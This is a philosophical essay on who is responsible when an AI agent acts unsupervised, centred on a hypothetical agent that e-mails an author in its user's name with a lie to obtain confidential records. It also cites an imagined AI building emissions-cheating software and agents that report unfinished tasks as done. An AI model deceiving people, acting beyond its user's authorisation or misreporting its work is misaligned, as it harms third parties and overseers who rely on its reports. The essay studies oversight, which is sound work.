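| 2 | | Someone else | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Oneself | Loans that clients couldn't afford | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 601 in both versions | Someone else | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | | Oneself | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

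In every comparison, participants gave the person more of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI system than when it was human, including when they were judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see the human member as freer to decide. In the second study, participants rated the person as more autonomous relative to an AI teammate than to a human one, and a statistical analysis linked this to about 5 points of the 12-point difference in responsibility. The experiment didn't vary perceived autonomy directly, so it doesn't prove that perceived autonomy caused the judgements. Neither a feeling of threat nor beliefs about the AI system's mind explained the effect.

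These results somewhat support the intuition, which Nyholm and Köhler share, that we should look to the human. They don't help us choose between the two accounts, because every participant read about a team and none read about the same employee using the same system as a tool. The stories also left out what Nyholm asks about, such as who could stop the system.

Participants also did not treat the person as the only one who could be responsible. They gave the employee average scores of 48 to 65, which left a large share of the responsibility for the AI system. Some participants may have blamed the system. But the sliders gave them no way to blame the bank or the developer, so some may have moved responsibility away from the employee without meaning to assign it to the AI system.

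Nyilasy and colleagues say that participants should have split responsibility evenly, because the stories gave no reason to blame one team member more than the other. That holds for two human colleagues. But if AI systems can't be morally responsible, an AI teammate can't have half the blame. The employee shouldn't automatically get all of it either, because she may have done nothing wrong.

The researchers didn't preregister the experiments, which used imagined cases at a single kind of business. The experiments also don't show what people think about AI agents that take the initiative. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect might reverse if people thought the AI system had broad delegated authority, which is close to what the weekend agent had. If perceived autonomy matters as much as they think, people might blame the researcher less because her AI agent worked alone for 63 hours.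 Köhler's norms support the opposite conclusion, because the risk she took was leaving the agent alone with her mailbox.

### The researcher's choice on Friday

Nyholm could hold the researcher responsible because she set the goal and had the power to stop the work. His questions also give a reason to hold the company responsible, since its training shaped how the AI agent pursued her goal. But he explains her responsibility by treating her and the AI agent as collaborators, even though neither responded to anything the other did from Friday evening until Monday morning.

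Köhler's argument requires only the researcher's decision to use the AI agent in this way. Reproducing an analysis takes data, code and computing time, so she had little reason to let the agent send messages she hadn't read. She could have had it save drafts for her to read on Monday. That would have delayed the work by a day or two, whereas an e-mail in her name could mislead someone or damage a working relationship. She therefore took a risk with other people's interests that she could easily have avoided.

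The company's responsibility depends on what it knew and what it told the researcher. If the company knew from tests that the agent sometimes lied to get past obstacles, and sold it without a warning, it was like a breeder who conceals that a dog bites. If it had warned customers to review outgoing messages and made this easy, the researcher would bear more of the responsibility.

Calling the AI agent the researcher's instrument doesn't make its lie hers, however. Köhler can say that the researcher used the agent carelessly and that the agent, if it can deceive anyone, deceived the author. Similarly, a dog's owner may be responsible when it bites a visitor, even though she didn't bite anyone herself.

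## Can people share in the action by fixing its terms beforehand?

People who fix an AI agent's terms before it starts can keep a good deal of control over it and remain answerable for what it does, but that probably doesn't make its actions partly theirs. The best reason to think it might comes from work on meaningful human control, whose defenders hold that someone can control a machine without being near it or watching it.

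### Control from a distance

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments wanted people to keep such control over the use of force, but nobody had a detailed theory of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based one on the theory of everyday responsibility developed by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led her to act responds to reasons and is her own. Agoraphobia can keep someone indoors even though she sees that she should go out and help a person in the street, so the process doesn't respond well enough to reasons. After brainwashing, a person's behaviour may respond to reasons, but the process isn't her own because the reasons are someone else's.

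Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for machines:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, so it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and also that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

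Good results don't prove that a system is tracking the right thing. In one example, a program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

We can test the weekend agent in a similar way. Suppose the researcher had been willing to lie to colleagues. Given the same instruction, the agent would presumably have sent the same message, so her honesty didn't affect what it wrote. Even if the agent had happened to write an honest message, that alone wouldn't have shown that her honesty affected it.

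Tracing extends the familiar idea that a driver who was too drunk to control her car is still responsible for the crash because she decided to drink. With machines, the relevant understanding may be split between people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both knows the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, so there is a responsibility gap.

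The weekend case could have the same pattern. The company may have known that its AI agent sometimes lied but thought that customers were responsible for their own letters. The researcher knew that people would hold her responsible for her mailbox, but she may not have known that the agent might lie. But if she could easily have found this out, she was in a position to understand it, which is enough for tracing.

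Neither condition requires anyone to be close to the action in space or time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander might control a weapon without anyone approving each attack, provided he understands it well and uses it only where it will follow his intentions. They also think that before relying on a system, users should check whether it will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot should with a cockpit's automatic systems. They think designers should make such checks possible.

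### Proximal and distal reasons

A person has many reasons, and a system may respond to some and ignore others. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange these reasons on a scale. Proximal reasons are simple and close to the behaviour, such as a driver's intention to steer right. Distal reasons are more general and usually more distant in time, such as the driver's plan to get home safely. Social norms and values lie further along the scale. Someone who takes a bus has a distal reason for the journey but leaves every turn to the driver.

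A self-driving car can respond perfectly to a driver's proximal reasons and still fail to respond to distal ones. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply this distinction to the fatal Tesla crash of 2016. The car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time, but he had handed over the steering. He also wanted to arrive alive, a distal reason that the car failed to respond to. It didn't detect the truck, and when he didn't react to its warnings, it couldn't respond by, for instance, slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane.

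The weekend agent had even less guidance. The researcher had no proximal reasons concerning the message, because she didn't know about it. The agent served one of her distal reasons, completing the reproduction, but went against another, treating colleagues honestly. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn that if following someone's general plan were enough for control, people would count as in control while holding "very loose reins". An instruction given on Friday can therefore provide meaningful control only if it also conveys the reasons that limit the plan.

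### The Secretary Agent

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) try to explain how people can convey such reasons. They call the person who delegates the work the principal, and her control over the terms of that work anticipatory oversight. Their running example is the Secretary Agent, an AI that handles the correspondence of another research-group leader. It sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and turns down unimportant requests, dealing with dozens of items an hour.

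If the group leader had to approve every item, she would lose most of the time she hoped to save. But if she checked only general patterns, she might discover a problem too late. Suppose the Secretary Agent declines several meetings in a week for good reasons, such as clashes with earlier appointments. Most of the declined requests are from students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The group leader cares a great deal about supervising students and would reject this pattern, even though no single refusal looked wrong.

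The weekend agent made a different kind of mistake, because its message was wrong by itself. The researcher could have caught it by approving only outgoing messages. Baum and colleagues allow for this, since they want AI agents to hand some decisions back to people. Their argument shows that reviewing every step defeats the purpose of delegation, but it doesn't justify removing review altogether.

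Baum and colleagues draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. People monitor automatic systems badly over long periods because their attention drifts. Baum and colleagues therefore want people to put more effort into planning and teaching beforehand and into learning afterwards.

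Managers have long delegated work to other people in this way. But a new employee picks up many of an organisation's values from colleagues, and her manager can ask whether she sees why something matters. Baum and colleagues think we can't rely on either with an AI agent, so the principal has to make her reasons explicit.

### Writing an agenda

They call the result a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which the weekend researcher might have filled in as follows.

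| Content | What it settles | What the researcher could have written |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What to pursue, and what comes first if aims conflict | Reproduce the analysis, but an honest account of why you couldn't is better than a result obtained improperly |
| Authorisation boundaries | Which actions, tools, data and people are off limits | Read my mail for background, but send nothing |
| Considerations | The values and norms to weigh when the rules don't settle a case | Colleagues trust what comes from me, and research records may be confidential |
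| Escalation triggers | When to stop and ask | If data is missing or you need to contact someone, save a draft and alert me |

No principal can list every relevant reason. Baum and colleagues adopt the working assumption that a fact that favours an action in one case can count against it in another. For example, the Secretary Agent may normally decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but not from one who is an old collaborator of the group leader. An agenda therefore has to state reasons that allow for exceptions, and its principal has to keep revising it.

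Part of the principal's agenda comes from her roles, before she writes anything. A supervisor has duties to her students, and a member of an institution has to follow its confidentiality rules. Baum and colleagues also use roles to answer a worry they find in Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022). The worry is that if some moral reasons apply to everyone, a system that responds to them isn't responding to anyone's reasons in particular, so we can't use tracking to determine who is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in an agenda apply to the principal because of the roles she holds. For example, everyone has a duty not to deceive people, but the head of a research group also has a particular duty concerning what goes out in her name.

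An agenda also needs something to make the AI agent follow it. Training can give the agent suitable dispositions, its internal design can restrict what it does, and outside barriers can block certain actions. The researcher could write "Send nothing" in her instruction, or she could remove the agent's ability to send mail. Removing it would work even if the agent were inclined to lie. Sumner similarly relied on the operating system when instructions weren't enough.

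After specifying the agenda, the principal lets the AI agent act and then inspects what it did. She uses what she learns to revise the agenda before the next run. Baum and colleagues call this cycle a spiral because each turn should improve the agenda. The principal can also learn about herself by inspecting the agent's actions. The group leader may not have realised how strongly she felt about seeing students until she saw how many the Secretary Agent had turned away.

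This suits an assistant that makes many small decisions over several months. The weekend researcher had only one run, and what she learns on Monday may protect the next person her agent writes to, but not this author. But she could have gone through the cycle once beforehand. Baum and colleagues suggest testing a draft agenda in simulated or isolated runs. On Thursday, for example, she might have hidden a dataset from the agent to see what it would do.

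### Answering without being at fault

If the researcher had taken all these precautions and the AI agent had still deceived the author in an unforeseeable way, Baum and colleagues would hold the researcher responsible in a sense that doesn't require fault. Kiener, one of the four, developed this idea in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024). A person is answerable if others can sensibly demand her reasons for what she did. She isn't necessarily blameworthy, because a good answer may show that she deserves no blame.

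Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it, and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. His main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child despite taking every reasonable care. Drivers have an obligation to guard against accidents, so Kiener thinks the driver owes the child's parents an answer even though he did nothing wrong. The answer might be brief, perhaps an acknowledgement of what happened and an assurance that he had been careful. But if he walked away, saying that the accident was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the family.

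The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and that the driver neither approves of hitting the child nor has any reason to drive differently in future. He also thinks people are answerable for something only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener replies that the driver had an earlier opportunity, when he could take precautions against accidents in general.

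This reply explains why the driver's precautions are relevant, but it's less clear why he would still have anything to answer for after taking them. Shoemaker could agree that the driver should speak to the family but still hold that he owes them kindness, not an account of his reasons. The disagreement matters less in the original weekend case, because the researcher was obliged to guard against misuse of her mailbox, had an easy way to do so, and has reason to act differently next time.

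Once the author asks her to answer, Baum and colleagues would let her respond in several ways. She could justify her agenda by showing that it was adequate, or offer an excuse, admitting a fault but explaining why it would be unfair to blame her for it. Both would be difficult because she had set no limits on whom the agent could write to.

Kiener's condition avoids some of the problems with Hanson's theory. The company that runs the mail server contributed to the harm, but presumably had no obligation to check whether customers' letters were true. The author also contributed to the release of the confidential records, but did have an obligation to protect them. So the author can demand an answer from the researcher, and may owe one to the people whose records were released.

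Kiener thinks such cases produce an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. He denies that each person bears less responsibility when more people are involved, so the researcher and the company could both be fully answerable for the message. But he admits that this creates a dilemma when many people have contributed. We can't in practice demand answers from all of them, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few.

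### Four ways to fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures, which help to show whether anyone was at fault:

- **Specification failure:** the principal's agenda is incomplete or unsuitable. She is at fault if she could reasonably have done better.
- **Translation failure:** the system can't put the agenda into a form that the AI agent can use. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, has to answer for this.
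- **Compliance failure:** the AI agent doesn't behave as the agenda requires. The provider has to answer for this too.
- **Inspection failure:** nobody properly compares what the AI agent did with the agenda. The principal is at fault if she skips the inspection or does it carelessly, but the provider has to answer if the records are impossible to read.

The message to the author involved a specification failure. The researcher gave the AI agent a purpose and a budget, but said nothing about contacting people or what to do if data was missing. Writing to the author was a fairly predictable result, since a human assistant might have done the same.

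The lie is harder to classify. If the researcher needed to tell her AI agent not to deceive anyone, the lie was part of the same specification failure. But nobody would expect her to tell a human assistant this, and Baum and colleagues accept that roles supply some norms by default. We can reasonably treat honesty towards colleagues as one of them. In that case, the lie was probably also a compliance failure, and the company has to answer for it.

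The message alone doesn't show whether translation failed. An investigator could find out more by running the AI agent again with an explicit rule against deception and checking how the system stored and applied the rule. If the rule never reached the agent in a usable form, translation failed.

By Monday morning, the researcher hadn't clearly failed to inspect the work. Baum and colleagues expect the principal to inspect finished work, though they also want the AI agent to raise some questions during a run. If the researcher accepts the results on Monday without finding out where the data came from, she will have failed to inspect them. That failure couldn't have caused the lie, but it could keep the author from learning about it.

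### Luck and the appearance of control

Suppose a second researcher gave her AI agent the same careless instruction on the same Friday, but no data was missing and the agent wrote to nobody. She took the same risk without the consequences. Philosophers call this moral luck, because something outside the two researchers' control seems to affect how we judge them.

Baum and colleagues think that on their account, luck instead affects whether a principal's agenda happens to cover whatever comes up. They say she is answerable for an omission whether it was careless or unlucky, but can offer an excuse if she couldn't reasonably have foreseen the problem. This is their reply to the worry that people would treat every unlucky omission as carelessness. They also think that anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck with it.

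This protects a careful principal from unfair blame, but it does less to explain how we should treat the lucky researcher. Kiener's condition starts with a harm, and this researcher's agent harmed nobody, so no author can ask her for an explanation. We can still criticise both researchers equally for the instruction they gave. Luck then affects who has to explain herself to a victim, but not how careless either was.

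Anticipatory oversight can also create an illusion of control. A company might keep detailed agendas and inspection records to satisfy regulators while its AI agents carried on as before. Baum and colleagues accept that their account doesn't prevent this, but they think it makes the pretence easier to detect. An agenda may be a pretence if it lists rules without giving reasons, and a real inspection looks for patterns across many actions instead of just recording that someone held a review. The principal also remains answerable even if she completed all the paperwork.

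These replies work best if someone outside the company can investigate. The person who wrote the original analysis believed the false message, and so had no reason to demand an answer. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that people affected by an AI agent need recognised standing and enough resources to challenge it. In this case, the researcher would first need to tell that person that there was something to challenge.

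Inspection also takes time and reliable records. Baum and colleagues point out that some AI agents in experiments by Shapira and colleagues reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished, so a principal can't safely rely on an agent's own summary. They think present systems probably don't meet their account's requirements, and they conclude that people should wait until systems do before putting them to high-risk uses.

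### Whose action is it?

Baum and colleagues aim to show that people can be responsible for work they delegate. They don't claim that a principal and her AI agent form a single agent, but one could try to infer this from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who cite Clark and Chalmers and consider treating autonomous systems as part of the process by which people decide and act. If an AI agent tracks its principal's reasons and she has accepted it as her way of getting things done, that process might count as her own. She would then be acting whenever the AI agent acted, just as someone who decides a question by tossing a coin still decides it herself.

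If people can share in an action by fixing its terms beforehand, defenders of hybrid agency would have an answer to the problem of the absent user. The researcher and the AI agent weren't coupled over the weekend, but a good agenda could have let her reasons guide the agent while she slept.

But the inference is largely circular. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask what follows if we treat the system as part of the person's decision-making, but don't argue at length that we should. Nor does the system belong to a person's decision-making just because it tracks that person's reasons. On their account, a system can track the reasons of designers or lawmakers instead of its user's. A self-driving car that obeys the speed limit is responding to the legislature's reasons, even though the legislature isn't driving it.

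People also track each other's reasons without becoming one agent. A human secretary may know which invitations her employer would refuse, and she would start accepting them if he changed his mind. She still writes the letters herself, although he is answerable for the policy. Baum and colleagues base their account of anticipatory oversight on this kind of delegation, in which one party sets the terms and another does the work.

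Even if we accepted the inference, it wouldn't cover the false message. The AI agent didn't track the researcher's commitment to honesty when it wrote to the author, so the process behind the lie didn't respond to her reasons as required. She might share in running the analysis, but not in the deception. She would still have to answer for the deception, because Kiener's condition depends on what she contributed to and was obliged to guard against, not on whether the action was hers.

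## Does an AI agent still mediate between people when nobody is watching it?

An AI agent can still mediate between people when nobody is watching it, provided its work reaches somebody. The original analyst read the weekend agent's message and acted on it, so the agent mediated between two people even though one of them knew nothing about it. The mediation view explains well why the message worked, but it is less helpful for deciding who is accountable for it, because the view's defenders think people and technologies share moral agency.

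### Four relations with technology

Much of the mediation view goes back to the philosopher Don Ihde, who distinguished four relations between people, technology and the world. An online FutureLearn course and *What Things Do (Part 4)*, a review of a book by Verbeek, illustrate these relations with everyday devices.

| Relation | How it works | Example | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
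| Embodiment | The device becomes part of how someone perceives the world | Eyeglasses | Perceive or act through the device |
| Hermeneutic | The device represents the world, and someone reads the representation | A thermometer | Read and interpret it |
| Alterity | Someone deals with the device itself, while the world recedes | A video game | Interact with it |
| Background | The device shapes someone's surroundings but stays out of sight | Heating | Nothing, beyond being there |

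Embodiment, hermeneutic and alterity relations need someone to be using the device. A background relation doesn't, since heating warms a room whether or not anyone thinks about it. But the heating shapes nobody's experience while everyone is away.

The researcher had none of these relations with her AI agent over the weekend. She didn't perceive anything through it, read its output or talk to it. It also wasn't in the background in Ihde's sense, because it didn't affect how she experienced the weekend. She will have a hermeneutic relation with it when she reads its results on Monday.

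The author did have a relation with the AI agent during the weekend, but mistook it for ordinary correspondence with a colleague. It would have been an alterity relation if the author had known the colleague was an AI system. Ihde's relations describe how technology figures in a person's experience, so they don't easily capture a case in which that experience is mistaken.

### What an ultrasound scan does to a decision

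Verbeek (2008) applied Ihde's approach to ethics in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*. His example is ultrasound, which he thinks does much more than show parents the fetus. At 11 weeks a fetus measures about 8.5 centimetres, but on the screen it looks as big as a newborn. It also seems to float free of its mother's body. Both features encourage parents to see it as a separate person.

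The scan also turns the fetus into a possible patient. Doctors can estimate the risk of Down's syndrome by measuring the thickness of the fold at the back of its neck. To be certain, the parents need a further test, amniocentesis, which causes a miscarriage in about one case in 250. They therefore have to decide what to do about a risk they might never have known about. Refusing the scan has also become a choice. Verbeek notes that even parents who want the scan only for a due date may find themselves trying to read the practitioner's face.

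He concludes that moral agency is distributed over people and artefacts. The parents' intentions arise from their dealings with the scanner, so he thinks they belong to the association of people and technology, not to a human "prime mover". He also says we can't reduce them to what designers or users explicitly delegated to the device. He disagrees with Aaron Smith, who thought there is always a human prime mover, even if it is hard to find in complicated cases.

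The point about delegation seems to fit the weekend agent, whose lie went beyond anything the researcher had asked for. But the ultrasound example supports a weaker conclusion. The scanner changes how the parents see their options, and then the parents decide. The researcher never saw any options for the message, so the AI agent had no decision of hers to shape.

The author, however, did decide to release the records. The false sentence presented them as a journal requirement, which turned a favour to a colleague into an obligation, much as a scan turns expecting a child into choosing whether to have one. Verbeek's analysis therefore fits the author's decision better than it fits the lie.

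### Delegating to a speed bump

Verbeek's other main influence was Latour, who wanted to "give activity back to objects", as the abstract of *On Technical Mediation* (1994) puts it. In one of his best-known examples, engineers want drivers on a university campus to slow down, and they build this aim into a concrete speed bump. As FutureLearn explains, the bump translates one goal into another, so drivers who ought to slow down for the sake of other people now do so to protect their car's suspension.

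Latour calls the behaviour that designers build into an object its script, and handing a task over to the object delegation. The speed bump does the work of an absent police officer, and keeps doing it long after the engineers have left. The researcher's absence therefore doesn't show that her AI agent had stopped mediating. But a speed bump needs a driver to act on. Similarly, the AI agent wasn't mediating between the researcher and the author while it ran statistical tests on Friday night, and began to do so only when the author opened the message.

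People can also delegate moral demands to machines. Latour imagines a car that won't start until the driver has fastened the seat belt, and compares it with a driver who buckles up out of habit. A police officer would see the same law-abiding driver and car in both cases, so Latour asks whether the morality lies in the car's wiring or in the driver's nerves. The researcher could have delegated some of her caution in the same way by blocking outgoing mail.

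The AI agent also differs from the speed bump because it started with a script, made up of its training and the researcher's instruction, but worked out new aims as it went along. The engineers knew what their bump would do to each car, and it has done the same thing ever since. If it delays an ambulance, that is an unwelcome effect of the original script. The agent's new aims are a greater difficulty for the mediation view than the researcher's absence.

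### Goals that arise along the way

In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, Latour uses the example of a person with a gun to explain how new goals arise. He thinks the person and the gun change each other, so he rejects both the gun-control slogan that guns kill people and the American gun lobby's slogan that people kill people.

Suppose an angry man isn't strong enough to take revenge with his bare hands, so he picks up a gun. Latour describes three things that might happen:

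- The man keeps his original goal, and the gun is only a tool for reaching it.
- The gun's script takes over, and the man does what guns are made to do.
- A new goal appears that matches neither of the others. The man only wanted to hurt someone, but with a gun in his hand he wants to kill.

Latour thinks the last of these is the most common. The actor is then the combination of the man and the gun, rather than either alone, and Latour says everything that took part has to share responsibility.

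Longer actions contain goals within goals. A chimpanzee that wants a banana picks up a stick, finds it blunt, and stops to sharpen it. Latour says the chimpanzee and the stick reach the banana together. He mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that the original goal can get lost in a maze of such subprograms. The weekend agent also had nested goals: to reproduce the analysis, find the missing data, get it from the author, and give the author a reason to hand it over. The original goal wasn't lost, since each of the others served it.

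But in the gun example, a person acquires the new goal, since the man with the gun comes to want to kill. The researcher had no more wish to deceive anyone on Saturday than she'd had on Friday. Latour could reply that nonhuman participants have goals too, since he allows this for guns. In that case, the aim of deceiving the author belonged to the AI agent, and it is unclear why we should also attribute it to a combination that includes the researcher. Giere's objection to Hanson also applies to Latour's remark about sharing responsibility, because taking part in an action isn't enough to make something responsible for it.

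### Users, designers and artefacts

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, keep the idea that people and artefacts produce outcomes together, but separate it from responsibility. They distinguish causal agency, which is bringing something about, from intentional agency, which is doing so because of one's intentions. Triadic agency combines the two. Users delegate a goal to designers, the designers create an artefact to achieve it, and the artefact supplies the necessary causal power. By "users" they mean whoever commissions the artefact, not necessarily the people who operate it.

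Johnson and Verdicchio use the Volkswagen emissions fraud as their example. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that software in the company's diesel cars could detect an emissions test. The software reduced emissions during the test and let them rise on the road to as much as 40 times the legal limit. Top management wanted cars that performed well and passed the test, the engineers wrote the software, and the software made the cars appear to comply. Johnson and Verdicchio count the managers, the engineers and the software as part of the agency behind the fraud, but they hold only the people responsible, because only people have intentions.

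Even here the cheating may not have been the users' idea. Management claimed that the engineers had secretly added the software after realising that the engines couldn't meet the standard. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that management had still set the goals and created a culture in which engineers were afraid to report failure. So a user can bear responsibility for a method that someone else chose.

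They then imagine that Volkswagen replaces the engineers with an advanced AI and tells it to pass the test without making the car more expensive. The AI reports success, and investigators later find that it has built the same cheating software. This is very close to the weekend case, because in both someone sets a legitimate goal and an AI system reaches it by a deception that no person chose.

Johnson and Verdicchio still place the AI in the triad, in the designer's position, but they think it has only causal agency and so can't be malicious or negligent. They look for responsibility further back, among the people who commissioned and built the AI. Management might have asked for a system that solved problems whether or not the solutions were legal. The AI's designers might have failed to ask whether it would have to follow the law. If other AI systems had built the AI, Johnson and Verdicchio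 would keep going back until they reached people.

For the weekend agent, this method leads to the researcher who set its goal, and to the company that decided to create such an agent and whose engineers trained it. In the imagined Volkswagen case, management commissioned both the AI and the car software, so much of the responsibility falls on management. In the weekend case, responsibility may be divided between a customer and a company that have never spoken to each other. Johnson and Verdicchio don't try to settle how to divide it even in their own example.

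Tracing a harm back to people also doesn't show that they did anything wrong. Because people built the first AI systems, a harm caused by AI can always be traced to someone, but that person may have taken every reasonable precaution. Johnson and Verdicchio expect to find at least negligence. Their practical reason for looking only at people is that holding people responsible motivates them to behave well. This is a good reason to look for negligence, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone was negligent.

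Like Hanson's theory, the triad doesn't explain the intention to deceive. The users and designers are supposed to supply the intentions, but in the imagined case they supply only the intention to pass a test. Johnson and Verdicchio won't attribute the intention to deceive to the AI because they think intentions are not computational, though they admit they have no decisive evidence for this.

### A wristband between therapy sessions

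Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, criticise Johnson and Verdicchio from the other side. They reject the contrast between people who act intentionally and machines that merely function, because people often act automatically too. They argue for "co-agency", in which people and machines produce an action together, each contributing some purposeful and some automatic behaviour.

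They illustrate this with Noah, a boy whose story they base on two research projects in child psychiatry. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he learned to wash his hands regularly to protect his family, and over the next few years the habit became a compulsion. In therapy, his family is offered a wristband that measures his heart rate and skin conductance. When his stress rises, the wristband gives him a gentle impulse as a reminder to use the techniques he has learned for resisting the urge to wash.

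Noah sees his therapist for 45 minutes a week, and the wristband is meant to help him the rest of the time. It therefore mediates between therapist and patient when the therapist isn't watching. Kropp and Renner follow Latour in distinguishing an intermediary, which passes something on unchanged, from a mediator, which transforms it, and they think AI systems are nearly always mediators. The wristband selects and weighs its measurements, and it may adjust its own thresholds as it learns. It can also change what the people around it want. If Noah's family used its signals to keep him away from stressful situations, he might feel calmer, but his therapists would think this made his anxiety worse.

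An unwanted goal can therefore emerge even when everyone uses the device with good intentions. Yet Noah feels each impulse and can ignore it, and his therapist can find out within a week what the family has been doing. The author had no such protection, because nothing in the message showed that an AI system had written it, and nobody had arranged to review how the system was affecting the people it wrote to.

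Kropp and Renner argue that responsibility arises within the whole network, so we can't assign it to separate people or machines. They recognise the danger that therapists, technicians and families may then each assume someone else is taking care of things. To counter this, they propose seven guidelines for designing such networks. For example, people should be able to revise the system later, keep checking its data and models, and remain capable of managing without it. Kropp and Renner say they are not offering a definitive answer on how to organise responsibility.

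They come close to giving one, though, when they observe that somebody authorises the introduction of an AI system, and that this is never the system itself. They call the organisation's decision to bring in the system "the decisive moment". This suggests we can pick out some people in the network after all. In the weekend case, we could start with the researcher, who authorised the AI agent to use her mailbox.

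### Moral agency without responsibility

Fritz, Brandt and colleagues think, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, that this way of speaking does more harm than good. They list eight candidates for responsibility when a machine-learning system harms someone, from the developers of its algorithms to the employee who has to use it. They accept that the technology makes a moral difference, but they would reserve the words "agent" and "moral agency" for people. They criticize three philosophers, each on different grounds.

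Luciano Floridi calls a computer system a moral agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive and its actions have morally significant effects. He thinks such a system is "accountable" for these effects, meaning that people may modify, disconnect or delete it, but not responsible for them. Fritz and colleagues reply that an avalanche or a rabid dog can also do great harm, and nobody calls either a moral agent. They think the term is empty once it is separated from responsibility. We can repair or switch off a faulty system without calling it a moral agent.

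Their criticism of Johnson is milder. They agree with her that only people are responsible, but find it misleading to use "agency" for people, software and the two together. They would prefer a word such as "factor" or "cause" for the software's contribution. This dispute is mainly about wording, but the wording may have consequences. An essay on AIhub about AI agents argues that mistaking functional independence for moral agency lets people deflect responsibility.

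Fritz and colleagues praise Verbeek's description of how people and technology interact, but they think his account of moral agency is circular. Verbeek holds that intentions and freedom result from this interaction, but they argue that the interaction begins with people who can already reflect, decide and act freely. If nobody has these abilities until the interaction has produced them, we can't find anyone to hold responsible.

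Verbeek's article on ultrasound suggests a reply. He thinks of freedom as the way people relate to outside influences, not as the absence of those influences. Expectant parents can ask for a scan that shows only the due date, have every test, or refuse them all. Earlier experiences with technology have shaped these parents, but they can still reflect on what the next scan will do to them. This isn't circular if the influence runs back and forth over time, because people shaped by earlier technology can still decide freely about the technology they face now.

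This reply saves Verbeek's account of how people become moral agents, but it concedes much of what Fritz and colleagues want. If the parents can step back and decide how to use the scanner, and the scanner can't, that ability gives us a reason to hold them responsible, even though the scanner influenced them.

### Between the researcher and the author

Like extended agency theory, the mediation view can explain why the false message worked. The author thought the mailbox was an intermediary carrying the researcher's words, but the words came from a mediator that had decided whom to approach and what reason to give.

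On the mediation view, the AI agent has also put the researcher in a new moral position, much as the scan did with the parents. On Monday she will have confidential records she never asked for, and she will have to decide whether to use them, return them or tell the author how she got them. If she reads only a summary of the results, she may not realise she has anything to decide.

Verbeek's approach could also have helped her on Friday. He wants people to anticipate how a technology will affect their relations with others, so she might have asked how colleagues would take a letter that her AI agent had written in her name. She could then have had the agent disclose in every message that an AI system had written it. The author would have known this and might have checked the journal's policy before sending anything. The disclosure wouldn't have made the message true, but it would have reduced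 the trust that the lie depended on.

None of this determines who owes the author an explanation. The journal's reputation, the researcher's good name and the design of the e-mail program all helped shape what the author did, and the mediation view gives no rule for choosing among them. Johnson and Verdicchio's rule is to consider only people, which points to the researcher and the company. To decide what each must answer for, we still need to know what they could have foreseen and what they were obliged to prevent.

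## Is an AI agent a separate agent, and could it answer for what it does?

An AI agent can be a separate agent without being morally responsible for what it does. If agency depends only on how a system's internal states work together, the weekend agent qualifies fairly easily. Calling it a separate agent also helps explain whose intention lay behind the false sentence, which the other descriptions left open. But the AI agent can't easily answer to the author for writing it.

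### Three conditions for agency

List and Pettit worked out their account of agency for groups such as companies and courts. Köhler applies it to AI. On this account, a system is an agent if it has:

- **representations**, states that depict how things are in its surroundings;
- **motivations**, states that specify how it requires things to be;
- **a capacity to act on both**, so that it steps in when its surroundings don't match what it is after.

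Köhler thinks that even AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, probably meets these conditions. It has states that depict the position on the board and the moves that would lead to victory.

The weekend agent seems to meet them too. It registered that a dataset was missing, it was trying to reproduce an analysis, and it wrote to an author who had the data. If it had found the dataset in a public archive, it would presumably have downloaded it instead of writing to the author. So the message depended on both what the agent registered and what it was trying to achieve.

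To have intended to deceive, the AI agent must also have internally represented the journal as having no such rule and written the sentence anyway. The log might show whether it did. If the agent read the journal's policy and then wrote the opposite, we would have good evidence that it intended to deceive, at least in the functional sense. If it never looked up the policy, it made the claim without regard to whether it was true, which is closer to bluffing.

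These three conditions are easy to meet, as Köhler acknowledges. A thermostat registers the temperature, has a setting, and turns on the heating when the temperature falls below it. If that makes it an agent, the label tells us very little about the weekend agent.

### Degrees of agency

Some philosophers therefore treat agency as a matter of degree. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises two such accounts. Dung characterises agency by five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each AI system a profile based on its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They think systems with different profiles need different kinds of oversight.

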